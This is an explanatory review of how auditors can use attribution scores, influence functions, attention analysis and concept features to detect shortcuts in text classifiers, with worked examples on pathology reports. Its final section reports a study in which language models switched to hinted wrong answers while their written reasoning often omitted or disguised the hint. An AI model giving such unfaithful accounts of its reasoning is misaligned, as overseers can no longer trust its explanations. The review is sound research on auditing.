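Most tests of attribution methods, including the planted-cue tests on text, check whether a method finds a shortcut that the researchers already know. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would alert someone who did not know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images for one class.

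To confirm that a model used the signal, they took images that the model had not assigned to the affected class, added the signal and counted how many switched to that class. They called a model spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class. They then compared heatmaps, the image equivalent of highlighted words, using a similarity score on which 0.2–0.4 is weak, 0.5–0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high:

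- **Known signal:** the spurious model's heatmap for an image with the signal, compared with an ideal one that marks only the signal. Higher is better.
- **Cause for concern:** the heatmaps of the spurious and normal models for an image without the signal. High similarity means that nothing would alert the user.
- **False alarm:** the heatmaps of the two models for an image with the signal. High similarity means that a normal model may look spurious.

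The table gives the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation changes the backward pass to keep only positive signals.

| Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
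| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

All four methods marked the tag fairly well when it was present, but they did poorly on the blurred background. They also tended to mark the tag for normal models that did not use it. Guided backpropagation was best at finding the known tag and worst on the other two measures.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown signal. The cause-for-concern figures of 0.35–0.39 support this less than they seem to, because they mean the two models' heatmaps had low similarity on the paper's own scale. But two normal models might differ as much, and a user with only one model has nothing to compare it with.

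The user study tests the conclusion more directly. The researchers randomly assigned 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to a group that was told about possible spurious signals or a group that was not. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
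|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heatmaps made people slightly warier of the model that relied on a spurious signal but did not lead them to reject it, even when they knew about possible signals. Only concept scores led people to reject the model, and only in the group that had been told about possible signals. These scores measure how much the model's prediction of a class depends on a concept someone has already defined, such as stripes, so they cannot reveal a signal nobody has thought of.

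In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply that explanations contain more information than people can see. They also criticise the three measures. In their test, heatmaps of pure noise got almost the same cause-for-concern score (0.996) as ideal ones (0.991).

Their alternative replaces the human user with a trained classifier. They trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple computer-generated shapes, then used 70 of each kind to train the classifier to tell from one explanation which kind of model had produced it. They tested it on the remaining 30 of each. An accuracy of 0.5 would mean the explanations contained no usable information. With integrated gradients, accuracy was 0.72–0.83 on one dataset and 0.99–1.00 on the other. On the second dataset, accuracy was at least 0.98 even for images from unaffected classes without the signal,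 where a person would see nothing unusual.

This doesn't give an auditor a way to find an unknown shortcut. The classifier was trained on 140 models, and the researchers knew which ones had the signal because they had planted it themselves. The classifier may also have detected other differences between models trained on altered and unaltered images. The two papers are compatible because information about a shortcut can be present even when an auditor can't see it.

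Neither paper tested text, where an auditor has some advantages. A planted word is as visible as the hospital tag, and the auditor can combine scores from thousands of documents instead of judging single heatmaps. Style and length are harder to see, like the blurred background. The problem of signal-free inputs also applies fully to text. No score can point to a laboratory's wording in reports that don't contain it, so a sample should include reports from every laboratory. Scores can also produce false alarms, which an auditor can estimate by scoring a planted phrase with a clean copy of the classifier.

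### Ranking training documents by influence

Instead of asking which words in a document mattered, an auditor can ask which training documents led to the answer. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics for this purpose. It estimates how a prediction would change if one training example had more or less weight, without retraining the model:

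influence of z on x = ∇L(x) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L(z) is the loss on training example z, and L(x) is the loss on the document being examined, with the classifier's own answer as the label. Both gradients are with respect to the network's weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse converts one example's gradient into a change in the weights. A positive result means removing z should make the classifier less confident in its answer.

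Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, first checked that influence estimates work for BERT. When they retrained the model without the 10% of examples with the most positive influence, its confidence fell by 6.0% on sentiment and 11.6% on natural language inference. Removing a random 10% lowered confidence by 1.7% on sentiment and left it almost unchanged on inference.

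They then compared influence with gradient times input. On sentiment the two agreed: training sentences containing a test sentence's highest-scoring word tended to have more influence. On inference the pattern was the opposite. BERT correctly judged that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". One of the most supportive training pairs was "Because you're having fun" paired with itself. That pair shares no words with the test pair and has nothing to do with the passive voice, but its two sentences overlap completely.

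To measure this pattern, Han and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to the training pairs' overlap and influence. A positive coefficient means the pairs with the strongest influence, for or against the answer, have the most overlap. The coefficient averaged about 0.0033 on HANS and 0.00065 on ordinary MNLI pairs, so BERT seems to depend less on overlap in natural text. When they added "not" to the second sentence of HANS pairs, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005, and the coefficient for negation rose from −0.0011 to 0.0003.

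The method returns examples, so an auditor still has to notice what they have in common. Even a clear pattern does not prove that the classifier learned the association, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. The words in HANS pairs overlap completely, and the influential training pairs may simply resemble them. The method is also slow. Ranking 10,000 training examples for one test input took about ten minutes, so 1,000 inputs would take about a week, and a cancer registry may have far more training reports.

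### Attention heads that decide early

Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names in film reviews and looked for the components of GPT-2 through which a name changes the answer. They ran each review twice, once with the planted name and once with a neutral name of the same length. They then copied the output of one component at a time from the neutral run into the planted-name run and measured how much this changed the difference between the two labels' logits.

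A few attention heads in the last layers, especially one in the final layer, had most of the direct effect. Earlier layers, especially the first, added information about the actor at the position of the name. The late heads took this information from that position and passed on evidence for a label. Eshuijs and colleagues call this a premature decision because the evidence comes from the name without the context of the whole review. Copying only this route into a run with a random name reproduced 57% of the planted name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones.

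Their scoring method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), doesn't need a known name. It takes one document, selects the heads whose output clearly favours a label, and scores each token i as

s_i = Σ_h a_hi · d_hi

a_hi is head h's attention weight on token i from the position where the model gives its answer. The factor d_hi is the difference between the two labels' logits that the head would produce from that token alone. This factor makes the score specific to a label, unlike a plain attention weight.

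HTA left a wider gap than LIME between the scores of planted and random names, which makes it easier to set a threshold. With the selected heads switched off, misleading names reduced accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, and accuracy on reviews with their original actors changed by less than one point. Other heads can sometimes compensate for those switched off, so the repair needs a separate test.

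HTA is also useful for combinations of words or numbers. In the rating "4/10", it scores "10" higher than "4" because the rating is complete only at "10". A high score therefore marks where the model has formed a judgement, and the evidence may lie earlier. Even when the model has used the whole sentence, the final full stop could get the top score because the model has stored the sentence's meaning there. An auditor who saw only the list of scores might mistake this for a shortcut based on punctuation. Eshuijs and colleagues tested the mechanism only on actors' names, so it is unknown whether associations with style or length work through similar heads.

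### Template features inside clinical models

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal vector for each token as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction stands for one recognisable concept. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* uses this method on two clinical models that use hospital discharge notes to predict whether a patient will die within 30 days of leaving. The dictionary has 8,192 directions, and 64 of them are active for each token.

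Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google language model, reads the ten passages that most activate each direction and describes what they share. If it labels a direction as a formatting or de-identification artifact unrelated to mortality in each of three separate runs, the method subtracts that direction's contribution while fine-tuning the classifier. The paper calls this procedure CAST. The artifacts it found include line breaks in lists, the move from a "response" section to a "plan" section, tick-box notation and the placeholders that replace names and dates. An auditor can read these descriptions instead of guessing what a high score on a bracket means.

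After training, CAST scores each concept j in a note with a version of gradient times input:

A_j = Σ_t z_tj (g_t · w_j)

In the score for concept j, z_tj is how active the concept is at token t, g_t is the gradient of the logit for death with respect to the internal vector at that token, and w_j is the concept's direction. On 30 notes, the ranking of concepts by this score correlated at 0.976 with the ranking from removing each concept in turn.

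CAST's gains are uneven. With one version of ClinicalBERT, CAST raised the AUROC from 0.832 to 0.858, but deleting the visible artifacts from the notes raised it to 0.855. With another version, deletion did not help, and CAST raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.843. Each result comes from a single training run, and all the notes come from one hospital. Blocking artifact directions improved the classifier, and blocking the same number of mortality-related directions harmed it, which supports the labels as a group. However, CAST subtracts every direction labelled as an artifact, whatever its effect, so the label alone doesn't show that the original classifier used that direction.

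No clinician checked the labels, and some look doubtful. Among the concepts that count towards a prediction of death, the paper presents one as a worsening of chronic lung disease, but its sample passage reads "temp > 101.5, worsening pain , / drainage", which looks like a standard instruction on when a discharged patient should call the hospital. In the paper's longer list, the concept with the largest score towards death is a soft abdomen, which is a normal finding. It may mark a template for the physical examination, but CAST leaves it in place because the label describes a clinical observation. An auditor should therefore read the passages behind the highest-scoring concepts, including those with labels that sound clinical.

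## What word scores show about a model's reasoning

Auditors use word and concept scores to support claims of very different strength. The table gives three examples, all about a hypothetical classifier that checks pathology reports for cancer.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A word moved one output | Without "malignancy", this report would get a lower score for cancer | The output for the same report with the word deleted or replaced |
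| The classifier depends on a term in general | "Malignancy" raises the score for cancer in most reports that contain it | Edits to a representative sample of reports, compared with control edits |
| The classifier reasons as an expert does | It weighs "malignancy" against negations and other findings, as a pathologist would | Correct answers on cases where expert reasoning and simpler rules lead to different answers |

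Word scores can suggest that a word changed an output or that the classifier depends on a term, and editing the text can confirm this. The scores cannot show that the classifier reasons like an expert, because very different ways of processing a report can produce the same scores.

### One word in one document

A score can mislead an auditor even about a single output if it measures something other than what the auditor wants to know. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that complete and linear methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour when they are applied to moderately rich classes of models, which include neural networks. A method is linear if, whenever one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are also the sum of theirs.

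A score of 0 doesn't show whether a small change to the input would raise or lower the output. For example, let f(x) = 4x(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. The output is 0 at both points, so any complete method, meaning one whose scores add up to the change in output, gives x a score of 0. But the slope at the input is −4, and lowering x from 1 to 0.9 raises the output from 0 to 0.36. The negated function, −4x(1 − x), also gets a score of 0, but its slope at the input is +4.

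The score is still correct for the full step from 0 to 1, which doesn't change the output. Auditors of text classifiers care more about whole words than about tiny changes to an embedding, but a similar mismatch can occur with words. Suppose a classifier's score for sepsis is 0 for a note with neither "fever" nor "chills", 0.8 with only "fever", 0.6 with only "chills" and 0.5 with both. The score with both is lower because most training notes with both words described flu. In a note with both, adding "fever" first raises the score by 0.8, and adding it second lowers the score by 0.1. The Shapley value of "fever" is the average, +0.35, yet deleting the word would raise the score.

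The theorem concerns what can happen across a whole class of models, and a particular trained classifier may not be one of the bad cases. In the planted-cue tests, several methods found the cue far more often than chance, so a score can be informative even though it comes with no guarantee. The paper's remedy is to define the task precisely and query the model directly. For example, an auditor who wants to know what deleting "fever" would do can delete it and rerun the classifier.

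### Words that cancel noise

A term may have high scores in hundreds of reports without being linked to any diagnosis. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain how this happens with two sensors that record brain activity. One sensor picks up the signal of interest plus noise, such as a heartbeat, and the other picks up only the noise:

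x1 = signal + noise

x2 = noise

Subtracting x2 from x1 recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The weights have the same magnitude, although x2 contains no signal.

The same thing can happen with words. Suppose each standard paragraph in a pathology report includes "carcinoma" and "disclaimer" once, and cancer reports have as many of these paragraphs as benign ones. A classifier could count the mentions of "carcinoma" and subtract those of "disclaimer", which leaves the mentions in the diagnosis. A report that mentions "carcinoma" twice in the diagnosis and has three standard paragraphs contains "carcinoma" five times and "disclaimer" three times. Gradient times input gives the words total scores of 5 and −3, so "disclaimer" looks like strong evidence against cancer.

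Deleting "disclaimer" once would raise the classifier's output by 1, so the classifier does depend on the word. It uses the word to offset mentions of "carcinoma" in the standard paragraphs, not because it associates the word with benign reports. Removing the word from all the texts would make the classifier worse, because it would then count those mentions as part of the diagnosis. Deleting a whole standard paragraph shows the offset, since the counts of both words fall by 1 and the output stays the same.

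An uninformative input can get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, one input correlates with the label at 0.83 and the other at only 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 by giving the uninformative input twice the weight of the informative one.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) criticises popular attribution methods for giving importance to such inputs, which it calls suppressor variables. The criticism is fair if a scientist reads the scores as a list of signs of disease. But an auditor wants to know what the classifier uses, so a score that left out the classifier's dependence on "disclaimer" would be less useful.

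For linear models, Haufe and colleagues propose a second score, the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the pathology example, the output doesn't vary with the number of standard paragraphs, so "disclaimer" gets 0. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to other models. Its method fits a local linear explanation, such as LIME's, and measures how each input varies with that explanation's output among similar training examples. In a toy problem with three inputs, LIME, Kernel SHAP and the gradient all gave substantial weight to an input that only cancels noise, and the new method reduced that weight to almost zero. The method needs enough similar training examples, and its larger tests used images. An auditor could report both scores, because the first shows which words the classifier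 reacts to and the second shows which words tend to accompany its answer.

### High scores without a learned association

A high score may also reflect properties of the input rather than anything the model learned about the labels. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help predict the label. In the third, there was no watermark.

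The classifiers trained with the misleading watermark used it, as shown by the drop in their AUROC from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark appeared equally often on cats and dogs in the test images. But five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of relevance propagation, highlighted the watermark under all three training conditions. The watermark's presence in the test image accounted for more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, compared with at most 3% for the training condition.

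Some of this importance may reflect a real effect. Classifiers trained without the watermark were slightly less accurate when it appeared on half of the test images (0.87 instead of 0.90), so it affected their outputs. The classifiers trained with the watermark on half of the images in each class are better evidence for the criticism, because their accuracy was almost the same with and without it.

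When Clark and colleagues encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones, the watermark received much less importance. They did not test text, and words have no bright edges. But gradient times input on text similarly multiplies the gradient by the embedding, so a token with an unusually large embedding might get a high score for that reason alone. An auditor can check this by training a copy of the classifier on data in which the suspect phrase is equally common in every class. If the phrase scores as high in the copy, its score in the original is poor evidence that the classifier learned a shortcut.

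### Rankings that depend on the training run or the method

Words that nearly always occur together may not have a reliable order of importance. Suppose "frozen" and "section" always appear together in a registry's reports. One training run may produce a classifier that relies on "frozen" and the next may produce one that relies on "section", with both giving the same answers on every report. Ranking "frozen" first would then be right only for the first classifier.

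Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that this conflict is unavoidable when features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together. No ranking can then be faithful to the model, stable and complete (ordering every pair of features) all at once. They checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. Their solution averages SHAP scores over several trained models, which would give "frozen" and "section" about the same score. But this average describes the training procedure, and an auditor usually has to judge one deployed classifier. It is simpler to treat "frozen section" as a single unit and edit both words together.

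Rankings also depend on the attribution method. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists and made the comparison of six methods that Sarpong and Commey cite. Of the interviewees, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

Krishna and colleagues then explained an LSTM's classifications of 7,600 news sentences by topic. For each pair of methods, they measured rank agreement, the share of the top 11 places in which both methods put the same word. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. It can be this low even when two lists share most of their words. For example, the lists A, B, C, D and E, A, B, C share three of their four words, but their rank agreement is 0 because no word has the same place in both. The low scores therefore don't show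 that the methods disagreed about more than 90% of the top words, as Krishna and colleagues interpret them. Counting shared words regardless of their place gave 0.61 for the plain gradient and gradient times input, one of the pairs that agreed better, which means that even those two methods disagreed about roughly four of the 11 words.

In a separate study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations for a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. About a third of their reasons for preferring an explanation concerned the method's theory or publication date, and about another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. An explanation that matches intuition is plausible, but it doesn't necessarily reflect how the model reached its prediction.

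The paper also reports that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary rules or offered no way to resolve disagreements. This figure comes from only 14 people who had encountered the problem in their own work. Seven used personal rules, such as picking a favourite algorithm, and five had no answer. The other two suggested measuring how well each explanation fitted the model.

Two methods can give different scores without either being wrong. In the toy classifier with two redundant cue words, leave-one-out scores correctly predict the effect of deleting one word, while the Shapley values add up to the effect of deleting both. Sarpong and Commey conclude that it usually makes little sense to ask which explanation is correct before specifying what the scores should measure.

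### Identical scores from different reasoning

Even if all the attribution methods agreed, their word scores would not show that a classifier reasons like an expert. For example, two hypothetical classifiers could score the phrase "no evidence of malignancy" for cancer in different ways. The careful one gives a score of 2 if "malignancy" appears without a negation, and 0 otherwise. The crude one adds 1 for "malignancy" and subtracts 1 for "no", wherever the words appear.

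Both classifiers give the phrase a total score of 0, with Shapley values of +1 for "malignancy" and −1 for "no". In the careful classifier, "malignancy" raises the score by 2 when added before "no" and by 0 when added after it, which averages 1. A pathologist would probably accept either explanation, since "no" should count against cancer here.

The careful classifier gives 2 to a report that reads "malignancy confirmed, no fever", and the crude one gives it 0. The word scores differ too, because "no" now scores 0 in the careful classifier and −1 in the crude one. Word scores can therefore be evidence that a classifier doesn't reason as an expert would, if the auditor examines a document where the two ways of reading lead to different results.

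Checking word scores against expert knowledge is not enough to establish how a model reasons. Zhou, Booth and colleagues mention a cancer model whose important features researchers had compared with scientific knowledge, and they note that an accurate model may rely on other signals.

To support a claim that a classifier reasons like an expert, the auditor needs cases where expert reasoning and simpler rules give different answers. For pathology reports, these could include negated diagnoses, an old diagnosis that a later finding overrides, and reports from a laboratory the classifier has never seen. Experts should write down the correct answers before anyone runs the classifier. If it gets these cases right, it behaves like an expert on that kind of problem, but it may still reach the answers in another way. An owner can also deliberately build a model whose word scores mislead, so the auditor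 needs to test the model's behaviour as well as its explanations.

### Fragments that keep the same answer

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) looked for differences between models and human readers using input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the word with the lowest importance score for as long as the model gives the same answer. One model read a passage and correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When the question was reduced to the single word "did", the model still gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

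By the sufficiency measure, "did" would be an excellent explanation, because the model is more confident with that word alone than with the full input. People understood little from such fragments. Their F1 score on 200 reading questions fell from 81% to 32%. On sentence pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, their accuracy fell from 76% to 28%, which is worse than guessing (about 33%). They still recognised 61% of contradictions, down from 76%, so the fragments were not always meaningless.

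In another case, the passage described where two American football teams had practised, and the question asked about the Broncos. "Broncos" had the lowest importance score of any word in the question. The model remained confident after this word was deleted, although a person could no longer tell which team the question was about. The low score was accurate and showed that the model was not processing the question properly. An auditor should therefore look for essential words with low scores as well as strange words with high ones.

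Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the models to be uncertain about the fragments. Input reduction then left an average of 5.0 words of each question, up from 2.3, but only 2.2 words of the second sentence in each inference pair, up from 1.5. Accuracy on complete inputs stayed about the same or rose slightly.

These models date from 2018, and newer ones may keep different fragments. But in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's 2026 tests with shuffled sentences, recent language models still got many answers right from text that had lost its normal meaning.

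### How people read highlighted words

People can also misread accurate scores. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from reviews, with each word shaded according to its supposed importance. The workers rated one word per sentence from 1 to 7 for its importance to the model. The researchers chose the shading at random, so a word's length carried no information about its importance. Even so, workers tended to rate shorter words lower than longer words with the same shading. Capital letters and a word's grammatical role also affected the ratings.

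The effect of word length also appeared with real scores from integrated gradients. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found it again with SHAP scores on Wikipedia sentences. They also found that the highlights on neighbouring words change how important a word seems. With random scores, for example, a strong highlight on "New" could make "York" seem more important, but a strong highlight on an unrelated neighbour could make a word seem less important.

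In a pathology report, the highlight on "adenocarcinoma" is much larger than the one on "no", so readers might underestimate the negation. The participants in both studies were laypeople, so pathologists may read highlights differently. Bar charts removed the effect of word length in the study by Schuff and colleagues, so they are a better default than coloured text. Scoring whole phrases would avoid showing "New" and "York" as separate pieces of evidence.

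### Stating what the scores should predict

Many of these problems are easier to handle if the auditor states which changes to the text the scores should predict. As a simple measure of error, the auditor can add up the scores of the words each change removes, compare the total with the actual drop in the model's output, and average the error over all the changes.

The two redundant cue words each have a Shapley value of 0.5. If the set of changes contains only the removal of both words, the predicted and actual drops are both 1, so the error is 0. If the set contains only the removal of one word at a time, the predicted drop is 0.5 but the actual drop is 0, so the error is 0.5. The same scores are therefore faithful for the first set but not for the second. A registry might require its scores to predict the effect of deleting any single phrase, and measure the error on reports it did not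 use to choose the method.

Developers can also train a model so that the chosen changes are familiar to it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report by the company Guide Labs, describes one such model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on masked text. It routes much of its prediction through a library of more than 33,000 named concepts, and the contributions to each output logit add up exactly. Its average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

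This design removes some of the guesswork about what a missing word means. But an exact sum shows only how much each part contributed to the logit. It doesn't show that a concept's name is right, and part of the prediction passes through components with no name. The owner also has to build the classifier on such a model, so the design does not help with a classifier already in use.

For existing classifiers, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist based on five choices behind attribution scores:

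- what it means for a feature to be absent
- which reference the method compares the input with
- which path it follows between the two
- which altered inputs count as close to the original
- which quantity it passes back through the network

The definition of an absent word can by itself decide whether a word gets any credit. Suppose "ductal" and "carcinoma" always occur together, in half of all reports, and a classifier outputs 1 if "carcinoma" is present and 0 otherwise. One definition replaces a missing word with a value drawn independently from the corpus. In a report with both words, "carcinoma" then gets a Shapley value of 0.5 and "ductal" gets 0. Another definition averages the classifier's output over real reports that contain the remaining words. Every report with "ductal" also contains "carcinoma", so each word gets 0.25, although the classifier ignores "ductal". Sarpong and Commey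 note that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent, which words in a text rarely are.

A registry's record might state that it used integrated gradients on the logit for ductal carcinoma minus the logit for lobular carcinoma, with a baseline of mask tokens, a straight path of 100 steps, and token scores summed for each word. The record lets another auditor repeat the calculation and see what the scores measure. It doesn't show that the scores are faithful, so the results of the planted-cue and editing tests should be reported with it.

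### Reasons that language models state themselves

When the classifier is a language model, the auditor can also ask it to explain its label. The explanation can mention things that no word score can isolate, such as the length of an operation or a missing test result, but it can also leave out the information that changed the model's answer.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each question came with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a suggestion from a professor. In 10,276 cases, the model changed its answer to the one in the hint. Young used three methods to judge whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it did.

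| Judging method | All models | DeepSeek-R1 | Hints that appeal to the model's wish to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for 38 text patterns | 74.4 | 91.6 | 96.8 |
| Text patterns, then three language models | 82.6 | 94.8 | 97.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7 | 74.8 | 53.9 |

The results differ partly because the methods applied different standards. The text search counted any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model used it as a reason. For example, a model may mention that a professor suggested an answer but present its choice as the result of its own calculation. In a 2025 study that Young cites, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints only 39% of the time, but they used different prompts and a different version of the model.

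The models failed to acknowledge the hint in at least 17% of all cases, according to every method in the table. The cases were exam-style questions with planted hints, so the rate could differ for a model that labels pathology reports.

An auditor can still use stated reasons and word scores to check each other. If the stated reason for a diagnosis is the tissue description but a laboratory's name has the highest score, the auditor can replace the name and run the model again. If the label changes, the stated reason was incomplete. If the label and its score stay the same, the high word score was probably misleading in that report. The auditor should also test reasons that sound sensible, for example by changing the recorded length of an operation when that length is given as the deciding factor.
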